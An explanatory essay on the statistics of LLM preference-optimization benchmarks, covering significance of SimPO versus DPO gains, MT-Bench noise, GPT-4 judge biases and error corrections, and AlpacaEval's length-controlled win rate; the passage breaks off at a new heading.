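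Meng and colleagues, to their credit, published error estimates for all nine methods in all four set-ups, and intervals for Arena-Hard. They describe the values as reasonable, with no sign of instability, and warn that small differences on MT-Bench may be random. Yet they write in the abstract that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches", even though the Arena-Hard intervals for Llama 3 8B Instruct overlap, at 32.0% to 35.9% for SimPO and 30.3% to 34.8% for DPO. Based on the widths of those intervals, the 1.2-point gap has an unpaired z-score of about 0.8. In these papers "significantly" mostly means "by a lot", and a reader who takes it in the statistical sense will be misled about half the time.

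I don't object to the everyday meaning of the word, but it is a poor choice in a results section with a table of numbers. Clerical errors are another reason to look at the numbers themselves. For Llama 3 8B Base, the SimPO paper's main table and appendix give the same three pairs of AlpacaEval scores for RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, but match them to the methods differently. The DPO and SimPO rows agree, so the discrepancy doesn't affect anything above.

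### The training run and the judge

All these tests treat the two trained models as fixed. A z-score of 5.3 on Mistral 7B Base means that this SimPO model would very probably beat this DPO model on a fresh set of similar prompts with the same judge. It doesn't show whether the gain would hold if both models were retrained with new seeds. The tests also don't account for the hyperparameter search. The search ranges that Meng and colleagues list allow 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO, which gives SimPO more chances at a lucky score. However, they chose the temperature for the Llama 3 Base models by trying five values with DPO, then used the same one for every method.

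The tests also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. On Mistral 7B Base, the set-up with the widest length-controlled gap, SimPO's answers are on average 26% longer than DPO's, and correcting for length reduces the lead from 8.3 points to 6.4. Other differences that could affect the verdicts, such as formatting, are harder to measure. Meng and colleagues print the two models' answers to a question about how to tell whether someone is really interested in a conversation or just being polite. Both answers recommend watching for active listening, body language and later contact, but the DPO model gives its advice in one numbered list, while the SimPO model sorts its advice under headings. Meng and colleagues consider the headings easier to read, though some readers would find the shorter list quicker. If GPT-4 Turbo rates answers with headings more highly than people do, part of SimPO's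 lead comes from that difference, and none of these tests can detect it.

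## MT-Bench: eighty questions and a judge that makes mistakes

The comparison of SimPO and DPO used 805 prompts and treated the judge's verdicts as correct. MT-Bench has about a tenth as many questions, so chance affects its scores more. Its makers also measured how often the judge disagrees with people, which makes it possible to estimate how the judge's mistakes affect a score.

### Two turns, two grades

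*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has ten handwritten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has two turns. In one question, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In another, the user gives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, then asks which $x$ makes $f(x)$ zero.

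GPT-4 grades each turn separately. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a grade from 1 to 10. The instructions don't define what a 6 or an 8 means. A model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

Grading answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing them in pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single grades may miss subtle differences between two models and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. In 2023 the differences were large enough for single grades to show. LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training, scored 2.61, the early chat model Vicuna 13B scored 6.39, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4 scored 8.99.

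### Ten training methods between 8.78 and 9.18

Papers on preference optimization now use MT-Bench to separate models that are much more alike. One example is *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* by Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025). Their method, γ-PO, replaces SimPO's fixed margin with a larger one for pairs with a clear winner and a smaller one for near ties, so the model learns less from doubtful labels. It can be added to SimPO or DPO. They trained four chat models with ten methods each, and this table shows the MT-Bench scores for seven of those methods.

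| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 9.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 8.78 |
| ORPO | 8.8 | 9.1 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.93 |
| SimPO | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 8.98 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 9.05 |
| β-DPO | 9.2 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.05 |
| γ-DPO | 9.2 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.10 |
| γ-SimPO | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.18 |

In the original, bold type marks the best score in each column. The best new method beats the best older one by 0.1 on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and ties with an older one on the other two models. Sun and colleagues write that both new methods "consistently achieve superior performance" across all models, but on Mistral γ-DPO scores 8.8 and plain DPO scores 8.9.

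How much of this is chance depends on how widely a model's grades vary from question to question, which the MT-Bench paper doesn't report. If the standard deviation is 2 on the 1 to 10 scale, the standard error of a model's score is $2/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.22. If two models' scores also have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference in a paired comparison is about 0.20. A gap of 0.1 would then be half a standard error, and a gap would have to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.1, the benchmark would need about 2,500 questions.

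Even if all ten methods were equally good, chance would separate the best and worst scores on one model by about 0.4 on average, under the same assumptions. The actual gap is 0.5 on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and 0.3 on Qwen 2.5, so the ranking on these three models could be almost entirely noise. Mistral is different, because KTO's score of 7.9 is six standard errors below the best score.

The averages in the last column are more precise than the single scores. Averaging would halve the standard error of a difference, to 0.10, if the four models gave independent results. But they all answered the same 80 questions, so the true standard error is somewhere between 0.10 and 0.20. γ-SimPO's lead over DPO is 0.125 before rounding, which gives a z-score between 0.6 and 1.3.

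MT-Bench can still detect large effects. The four models averaged 8.13 before preference optimization, and each of the ten methods raised that average by at least 0.65. The scores are therefore good evidence that preference optimization raises GPT-4's grades, but very weak evidence about which method raises them most.

### Why 160 grades are not 160 data points

Each model gets 160 grades, but we should divide by $\sqrt{80}$ rather than $\sqrt{160}$ because the two turns of a question aren't independent. In the math question above, $f(2)$ is 0, so a model that gets the first turn right has just found the answer to the second. A model that writes a poor blog post about Hawaii in the first turn has to work from that post when it rewrites it in the second.

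The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for questions that come in related groups, deals with this. Write $s_{q,t}$ for the grade on turn $t$ of question $q$, and $\bar{s}$ for the average of all $N = 160$ grades. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{q=1}^{80}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{2}(s_{q,t} - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds the two deviations within a question before squaring them. If both turns went well or both went badly, the deviations reinforce each other and the standard error grows. If the deviations were unrelated, they would cancel about as often as they reinforced each other, and the result would match the ordinary formula for 160 grades. The calculation above averaged the two grades of each question and treated the 80 averages as the data, which for MT-Bench gives practically the same answer as adding the deviations within each question.

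The size of the mistake depends on the correlation between the turns. At a correlation of 0.5, the ordinary formula gives 0.18 instead of the correct 0.22. As the correlation approaches 1, the second turn adds no information, and the ordinary formula gives only 0.16.

### Grades near the top of the scale

A standard deviation of 2 is less plausible for a model that averages 9 than for one that averages 6, because no grade can exceed 10. It is possible, for example if a model gets a 10 on 64 questions and a 5 on the other 16. A less extreme set of grades with the same average, such as 32 tens, 32 nines, 8 eights and 8 sixes, has a standard deviation of 1.2, which lowers the standard error of a difference from 0.20 to 0.12. A gap of 0.1 would still be smaller than one standard error, but the weakest scores on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would be harder to attribute to chance.

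The ceiling that reduces the scatter also hides real differences. Two models can both get a 10 for their blog posts even if one post is much better than the other. The remaining differences come from the few questions on which a model does badly. In the first pattern above, raising two of the fives to tens would lift the average by 0.125, more than the reported margin of 0.1 by which γ-SimPO wins on Llama 3. Because the scores of 9.2 and 9.3 are rounded to one decimal, the unrounded margin could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.2.

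A comparison with GPT-4 suggests that scores near the top of the MT-Bench scale have lost much of their meaning. The Llama 3 model trained with γ-SimPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 9.3, while GPT-4 scored 8.99 in 2023. But on Arena-Hard, the same Llama model has a win rate of only 37.3% against a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard's prompts are harder, and the two benchmarks may have used different versions of the judge, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the Arena-Hard result makes it hard to believe that the Llama model's higher MT-Bench score means it is better than GPT-4.

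As with AlpacaEval, MT-Bench scores from different papers can't be reliably compared. With GPT-4 as judge, none of the Mistral 7B Instruct models that Meng and colleagues trained scored above 7.8. Sun and colleagues report 8.9 for DPO on what appears to be the same starting model, although their DPO model does worse on AlpacaEval 2 than the one Meng and colleagues trained. Their higher MT-Bench score is probably due to differences in grading rather than training.

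### When the normal approximation fails

The multiplier 1.96 in a confidence interval comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but performs very poorly on small, specialized ones, usually giving error bars that are much too small. They put the limit at "a few hundred datapoints" in the paper's full title. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provide a Python library for them.

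The problem is easiest to see with right-or-wrong questions near the top of the scale. Suppose a model gets 78 of 80 right, or 97.5%. The usual formula gives an interval from 94.1% to 100.9%, though no score can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which stays within the possible range, runs from 91.3% to 99.3%. The usual formula sets the lower limit too high because it estimates the scatter from only two failures.

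MT-Bench grades have ten levels, and 80 grades are enough for their average to be roughly normally distributed, so the problem should be smaller than in this example. It gets worse when most grades are tens and a few failures determine the result. It is worst for category scores, which Zheng and colleagues plotted in an appendix. Each category has only ten questions, so with a standard deviation of 2 the standard error is 0.63 even if the formula holds.

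### How often GPT-4 and people agree

More questions would solve all the problems so far. They would not make the judge any better.

To test GPT-4 as a judge, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 questions and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On first turns, when neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. On 3,000 votes from the Chatbot Arena website, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time.

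These figures, which people often cite as proof that LLM judges are as good as humans, leave out more than a third of the votes. The omitted votes include ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When those votes are included as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on first turns and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

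GPT-4's higher agreement also doesn't mean that it judges better than a person. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. So any judge that tends to side with the majority will agree with individuals more often than those individuals agree with each other. An appendix to the paper explains this and gives the agreement between individuals and the human majority as 90%, which is a fairer standard for GPT-4's 85%.

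Agreement increased with the gap in strength between the models, which is the most important result for comparing training methods. It approached 100% for pairs like GPT-4 and LLaMA 13B, where one model is much stronger, and was about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs. Two versions of Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data with slightly different loss functions, are probably at least as evenly matched as any pair in that study, so the 85% figure is too optimistic for them.

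### Position, length and self-preference

Some of the disagreement is random, but some is systematic. Zheng and colleagues tested for position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice. They then asked a judge to choose between the two similar answers, once in each order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of questions. It chose whichever answer came first on another 30%, and whichever came second on 5%. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on only 24%.

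Position bias was strongest on questions where quality is a matter of taste. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of math and coding questions, but on 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. Like disagreement with people, the bias was worst in close comparisons, and it nearly vanished when the models differed a lot. GPT-4 was 98.8% consistent when comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA 13B.

Position bias is also the easiest bias to remove. A researcher can ask the judge for a verdict in both orders and count a win only if the two agree, or put the answers in random order, as AlpacaEval does. Random order doesn't stop the judge from favoring the first answer, but each model benefits equally often, so the bias becomes random error. MT-Bench's ordinary score avoids position bias because the judge sees one answer at a time.

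The study also found that the judges sometimes favored longer answers. When the researchers padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of the list each one contained, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in two cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred it in 21.

The evidence on self-preference is weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than human voters did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher than they did. GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the judges also favored some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data couldn't establish whether the bias exists. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

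In a comparison between DPO and SimPO, neither model is the judge, so self-preference in the strict sense can't help either of them. It could still matter indirectly, because many of these experiments use preference pairs made from the original UltraFeedback data, in which GPT-4 scored the answers. A method that fits those pairs more closely may produce a model that gives more of the kind of answers GPT-4 scores highly, and GPT-4 or its successor then grades the result.

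The judge also makes plain mistakes. In one example, a customer buys five books at 20 dollars, three at 30 and two at 45, for a total of 280 dollars. One model answered 115 and the other 295, and GPT-4 judged 295 correct. When the researchers gave it the problem without the two answers, GPT-4 got 280. In 20 trials on math questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the default instructions, 6 times when told to solve the problem first, and 3 times when given a reference answer it had worked out separately.

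### What judge error does to a win rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a correction for such errors. The correction is easiest to explain for win rates when there are no ties and each vote goes entirely to one model.

Suppose that people's preferences are the truth. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it picks the tested model's answer when people prefer that answer. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it picks the comparison model's answer when people prefer that one. If the true win rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

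$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1 - q_0)$$

The first term counts the tested model's deserved wins and the second counts its undeserved ones. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening, where an imperfect test is used to estimate how many people are ill. It requires $q_1 + q_0 > 1$, meaning that the judge does better than chance.

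Suppose a judge errs equally in both directions, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.8. If a new training method raises the true win rate from 50% to 54%, the measured win rate rises from 50% to only 52.4%. The judge's errors pull every win rate towards 50%, so the measured gain is only 60% of the true gain. Detecting it takes nearly three times as many prompts as with a perfect judge. At an accuracy of 0.7, close to the 70% agreement for evenly matched models, the measured gain is 1.6 points. If judges erred only in this way, published gains would be too small.

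A judge that favours one model is more dangerous. When two models are equally good, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75 is still right 80% of the time, but it gives the favoured model a win rate of 55%. On 805 prompts, that win rate is 2.9 standard errors above 50%, which is significant under an ordinary test. On 8,000 prompts, it is 9 standard errors above.

If the judge leans equally toward both models in a results table, their win rates shift by similar amounts, and the gap between them shrinks to 60% of its true size, just as it does with an even-handed judge. If the lean differs between the models, it can distort the gap further. Suppose the judge is even-handed, at 0.8 and 0.8, with the old method's answers, but the new method has taught the model a style that moves the judge to 0.85 and 0.75. People like both models equally, and each has a true win rate of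 50%. The table will show 50% for the old method and 55% for the new one. That 5-point gain is about the size of SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO, and no test that uses only the judge's verdicts can distinguish it from a real improvement.

### The human labels the correction needs

To apply the formula, researchers need estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$, and for these they need people's verdicts on some pairs of answers that the judge has also compared. If people preferred the tested model on $m_1$ of these pairs and the comparison model on $m_0$, and the judge compared $n$ pairs in the benchmark itself, the standard error of the corrected win rate is approximately

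$$\frac{1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

The first term under the root is the usual sampling error of a win rate. The other two come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and adding benchmark prompts doesn't reduce them. The division in front then enlarges the whole root, by a factor of 1.7 when both rates are 0.8. For the 95% interval, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary verdicts to each count and shift the center slightly, which makes the interval more reliable when there are few labels.

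The even-handed judge gave a win rate of 52.4% on 805 prompts. If people have labeled 200 pairs, split equally between the two kinds, the correction removes the bias and raises the win rate to the correct 54%. But the standard error is 5.6 points, and the interval, from about 43% to 65%, is far too wide to detect a gain of 4 points. Even with unlimited prompts, reducing the standard error to 1.4 points would take about 2,300 labels.

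Without a judge, about 1,270 human labels on a random sample of prompts would give the same precision. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be to improve on human labels alone. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.854, and even then the advantage depends on the true win rate. They checked seven recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, on Chatbot Arena votes. None was accurate enough, though the stronger ones came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on human-labeled AlpacaEval data, where the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

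In their main experiment, they estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The correction reduced the bias for all six. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

With few labels, the correction can make the ranking of models less accurate. Win rates were estimated on 100 random splits of the data, with 10% of the votes used as labels. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, the correction raised the share of splits that put all six models in the right order from 0% to 37%, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 7% to 40%. But GPT-4.1's uncorrected verdicts already gave the right order in 86% of splits, and correcting them lowered this to 46%. When 40% of the votes were used as labels, the correction helped again, giving the right order in 75% of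 splits, compared with 61% without it.

### Assumptions and a rival method

The correction treats people's verdicts as the truth, but two people agree only 81% of the time on first turns, even when ties are excluded. Lee and colleagues assume that some procedure, such as a majority vote, settles disagreements. Such a procedure would multiply the number of human verdicts needed.

They also assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled pairs as on the benchmark, and acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could break this assumption. This is a serious limit for preference optimization, because a new training method may change those things. Labels collected on an old model's answers can't show how the judge errs on a new model's, so researchers would need fresh labels for every model in the table.

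Applying the method to MT-Bench is even harder. The judge chooses among ten grades instead of two verdicts, so researchers must estimate the probability of each judge grade given each human grade, which takes 90 numbers instead of two error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or limiting which grades the judge can confuse. AlpacaEval 2's fractional preferences don't fit the two-verdict formula either, unless researchers first turn them into whole votes.

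Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles grades and fractions more easily. It takes the judge's average on the whole benchmark and adds the average difference between human and judge on the labeled examples. Suppose the tested model's win rate is 55% under the judge, and on 200 labeled pairs the judge favored it 110 times and people favored it 100 times. The estimate is then 55 minus 5, or 50%. With the leaning judge from before, the estimate's standard error is about 3.6 points, compared with 5.5 for the formula above.

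Lee and colleagues accept that rival methods can be more precise, but they object that prediction-powered inference is biased when the true win rate among the labeled pairs differs from the one on the benchmark. Their own estimate stays unbiased as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. This matters for a company that labels one batch of answers and reuses the labels for months, but much less for a paper with a fixed list of prompts, because the researchers can label a random sample of that list and the two win rates will then differ only by chance.

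To test whether one method beats another, people could also choose directly between the two methods' answers, without a comparison model. If they truly prefer the new method 54% of the time, about 1,225 votes give an 80% chance of a significant result. Zheng and colleagues paid their graduate students 20 dollars for 20 questions, so at that rate the votes would cost around 1,200 dollars.

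## AlpacaEval and answer length: a win rate that rose with longer answers

A judge that favours one model's style can raise that model's win rate, and no significance test will detect the bias. The best-documented example is answer length. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's 805 prompts under three conditions. With no extra instruction, its raw win rate was 50.0%, because it was compared against its own answers. The rate rose to 64.3% when they added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and fell to 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as it could while still giving the necessary information.

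The rise of 14.3 points is more than eight standard errors, so the choice of benchmark prompts can't explain it. It is also larger than any gap between SimPO and DPO on this benchmark, and a single sentence produced it without any training. Weaker models also gained. Claude 2.1 went from 15.7% to 24.4%, which put it ahead of a version of GPT-4 that had led it by 0.1 points. A highly significant gain is therefore not always evidence that a model has become more capable.

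AlpacaEval's makers knew that the judge favoured long answers, but they did not correct for length at first because the data they had analysed showed similar biases in people. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, they found that model developers could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

### A regression with three terms

To get the length-controlled win rate, nobody rewrites any answers. Dubois and colleagues instead fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a probability, to the judge's preferences and then remove the part that comes from length. With a fixed comparison model, the predicted preference for the tested model on prompt $x$ is

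$$q_x = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from DPO's loss, and the model term $\theta$ is the tested model's general strength against GPT-4 Turbo. A $\theta$ of zero means the two models are evenly matched, and a negative value means the tested model usually loses.

The length term uses $\Delta_x$, the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of GPT-4 Turbo's. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length influences the judge when it grades this model.

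The instruction term accounts for GPT-4 Turbo being harder to beat on some prompts than on others. If it is much better at code than at poems, most opponents will lose more often on the coding prompts. A high $\gamma_x$ means that opponents tend to do well on that prompt, and $\psi$ measures how closely the tested model follows this common pattern. The term explains some of the variation in the preferences, which makes the estimates of the other two terms more precise.

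The length difference passes through tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, before it is multiplied by $\phi$. A difference of half a standard deviation becomes 0.46, one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and four become almost exactly 1. The first extra paragraph can therefore sway the judge far more than the tenth. Tanh also preserves two properties of the raw win rate. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, because tanh is zero when the lengths are equal. Swapping the two models still turns a win rate into 100% minus its old value, because tanh changes sign when the length difference does.

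Dubois and colleagues used the whole leaderboard, more than 120 models, to estimate $\gamma_x$ for each of the 805 prompts, then held those values fixed. For each model they fit only $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores.

To get the corrected rate, they set the length difference to zero, which deletes the middle term, and average the remaining predictions:

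$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805}\sum_{x} \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)$$

### One model through the calculation

A hypothetical model with $\theta = -0.5$, $\phi = 1$ and $\psi = 1$ is somewhat weaker than GPT-4 Turbo, and the judge is more likely to prefer its answers when they are longer. In this example, the benchmark has three prompts and the length differences have a standard deviation of 800 characters.

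| Prompt | $\gamma_x$ | Extra characters | tanh | Preference with length | Preference without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing list | 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Python function | −0.4 | 400 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Birthday poem | 0.1 | −160 | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Win rate | | | | 47.2% | 38.0% |

For the packing list, the sum inside the logistic function is −0.5 + 0.91 + 0.3 ≈ 0.71, which gives a preference of 0.67. Removing the length term, 0.91, lowers the sum to −0.2 and the preference to 0.45, so the model won this prompt only because its list was much longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Its poem was slightly shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, so the correction raises the poem's score. Over the three prompts, the correction lowers the win rate by about 9 points.

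The calculation needs the difference in answer length to vary across prompts. Suppose a model's answers exceed GPT-4 Turbo's by more than two standard deviations on every prompt, so that tanh is always close to 1. The data then determine only the sum of $\theta$ and $\phi$. On a typical prompt with $\gamma_x = 0$, the pair $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 1$ fits almost as well as $\theta = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0$, but the corrected preference is 38% for the first pair and 62% for the second. The corrected rate for such a model would depend mainly on how the fitting procedure chooses between such pairs.

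### Why the length term carries a penalty

The procedure's rule for such cases is regularization, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. Dubois and colleagues put a weak penalty on $\phi$, so the regression attributes a result to the model's strength unless using length improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

Dubois and colleagues added the penalty to counter a trick that inflates the length-corrected win rate. Someone keeps a model's good answers that are about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and cuts all the others to a few characters. Because the short answers all lose and those of normal length do well, a regression without the penalty attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate if all answers were equally long. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, and the corrected rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with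 it. The penalty had no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

That still leaves 8.5 undeserved points. With a simpler correction, which averages separately over prompts where the model's answer was longer and prompts where it was shorter, the same trick gained 40.8 points.

### What the correction did to the scores

The table shows results for four of the six models in the experiment with instructions. Each cell gives the raw win rate followed by the length-controlled win rate.

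| Model | Asked to be brief | Left alone | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Correcting for length shrinks GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 41 points to 10 and nearly eliminates Mixtral's. Claude 2.1's corrected rate, however, still ranges from 18.2% to 30.3%, and asking it for detail raises the rate by 5.0 points, more than the gain reported for most new training methods. Some of that difference may be deserved, because omissions can make an answer worse regardless of its length. But a new model could get a "state of the art" result, even on the corrected measure, because its system prompt differed slightly from its rivals'.

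On the leaderboard of March 2024, the correction moved models a long way.

| Model | Average length | Raw | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual's Mistral, KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

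GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters. Correcting for length moved a tuned version of Mistral, a small open model, from almost 6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to more than 10 points behind.

The largest falls in rank were among open models with preference training, while proprietary models mostly rose. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that open developers had exploited the length bias. It is, but we can't infer intent from the table. The correction will lift nearly any model that writes less than GPT-4 Turbo and lower those that write more, whoever made them. For example, the open model Qwen1.5 72B Chat gained 10.1 points.

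A developer can also end up with long answers without ever looking at AlpacaEval. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) tested ten common reward models, which are often used to label preference pairs, on three kinds of GPT-4 answer to the same questions. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. Training on pairs labelled this way teaches a model to write more. Companies that pay for every token they serve and hear from their users have reasons to keep answers short. I think this explains much of the pattern, though a developer watching the leaderboard would have had little reason to fix the problem.

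### Is a longer answer a better answer?

The correction depends on the premise that length should not count, which Hu and colleagues dispute. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it contains, which tends to grow with length. When they repeated GPT-4's answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%, so length alone does not make GPT-4 prefer an answer. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Longer answers did better when they gave the reader more information.

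They then asked people to vote on three kinds of GPT-4 answer and compared the votes with both win rates. The third kind came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. They also held another vote after replacing the standard comparison answers with GPT-4 answers about as long as the ones being tested.

| GPT-4's answers | Human votes | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes at matched length |
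|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The raw win rate is within about 5 points of the first set of votes in every row, while the length-controlled rate differs from those votes by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length after the fact is unreliable.

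That comparison is unfair, though, because the length-controlled rate was never meant to predict votes on answers of unequal length. The last column is closer to what it is meant to estimate, and measured against that column, its errors are 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The match isn't exact, because the researchers changed the length of the comparison answer, while the regression adjusts for the length of the tested one. Still, the 9.5-point error in the last row is several times the size of a typical published gain, and it disadvantages the prompt that people liked best.

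The raw win rate is a fair guide to which answer people would pick as written, while the corrected rate estimates, with considerable error, which they would pick if the answers were equally long. This difference matters for results like AlphaDPO's on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where AlphaDPO and DPO had the same raw win rate. Any lead over DPO on that model appears only after the correction, so it depends on the regression having corrected for length by the right amount.

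Hu and colleagues compared the chat model Tülu 2 before and after DPO at three sizes. DPO made the model's answers 39% to 45% longer. Against the ordinary comparison answers, it raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the 7B, 13B and 70B models. Against answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. The two sets of gains aren't strictly comparable because the opponents differ, but most of the gain remained when length was matched.

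### A correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena

The main evidence for the corrected rate is that it ranks models more as voters on Chatbot Arena do. Dubois and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For $n$ models without ties it is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in the two lists. Over 38 models, the correlation was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the corrected one.

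The improvement isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The bootstrap p-value for the difference was 0.07 against the raw win rate and 0.06 against MT-Bench. The abstract reports the rise without mentioning this. Dubois and colleagues also tried other corrections, which scored 0.95 and 0.96 on the same comparison with the Arena, so the higher figure for the correction they chose is probably partly luck. I still think the improvement is probably real, because sensitivity to verbosity, which was measured separately, also fell by a large amount.

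A bigger problem is that a correlation over such different models can be high even when the benchmark ranks similar models wrongly. The leaderboard's win rates run from about 2% to 50%, and almost any sensible test will put Alpaca 7B below Claude 3 Opus. Suppose a benchmark scores ten models. Seven are unrelated, with win rates of 2%, 6%, 11%, 17%, 24%, 40% and 50%, and three are versions of one model trained in different ways, with win rates of 30%, 31.5% and 33%. People rank the ten models in the same order as the benchmark, except that they reverse the three versions. Two models are then two places off, so $\sum d_i^2 = 8$ and the Spearman correlation is $1 - 48/990$, or about 0.95.

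A researcher who used this benchmark to choose among the three versions would pick the worst one. With 38 models, such ranking errors lower the correlation even less. A benchmark could reverse the order of eight neighbouring models, getting all 28 comparisons among them wrong, and still have a correlation of 0.98.

Researchers in text summarization ran into this problem earlier. Their usual score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that the reported improvement for a new system was typically about 0.5 ROUGE points. The score's correlation with human judgments was near zero when they included only pairs of systems that close. Researchers had validated ROUGE on pairs that were easier to rank.

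### Close pairs of models

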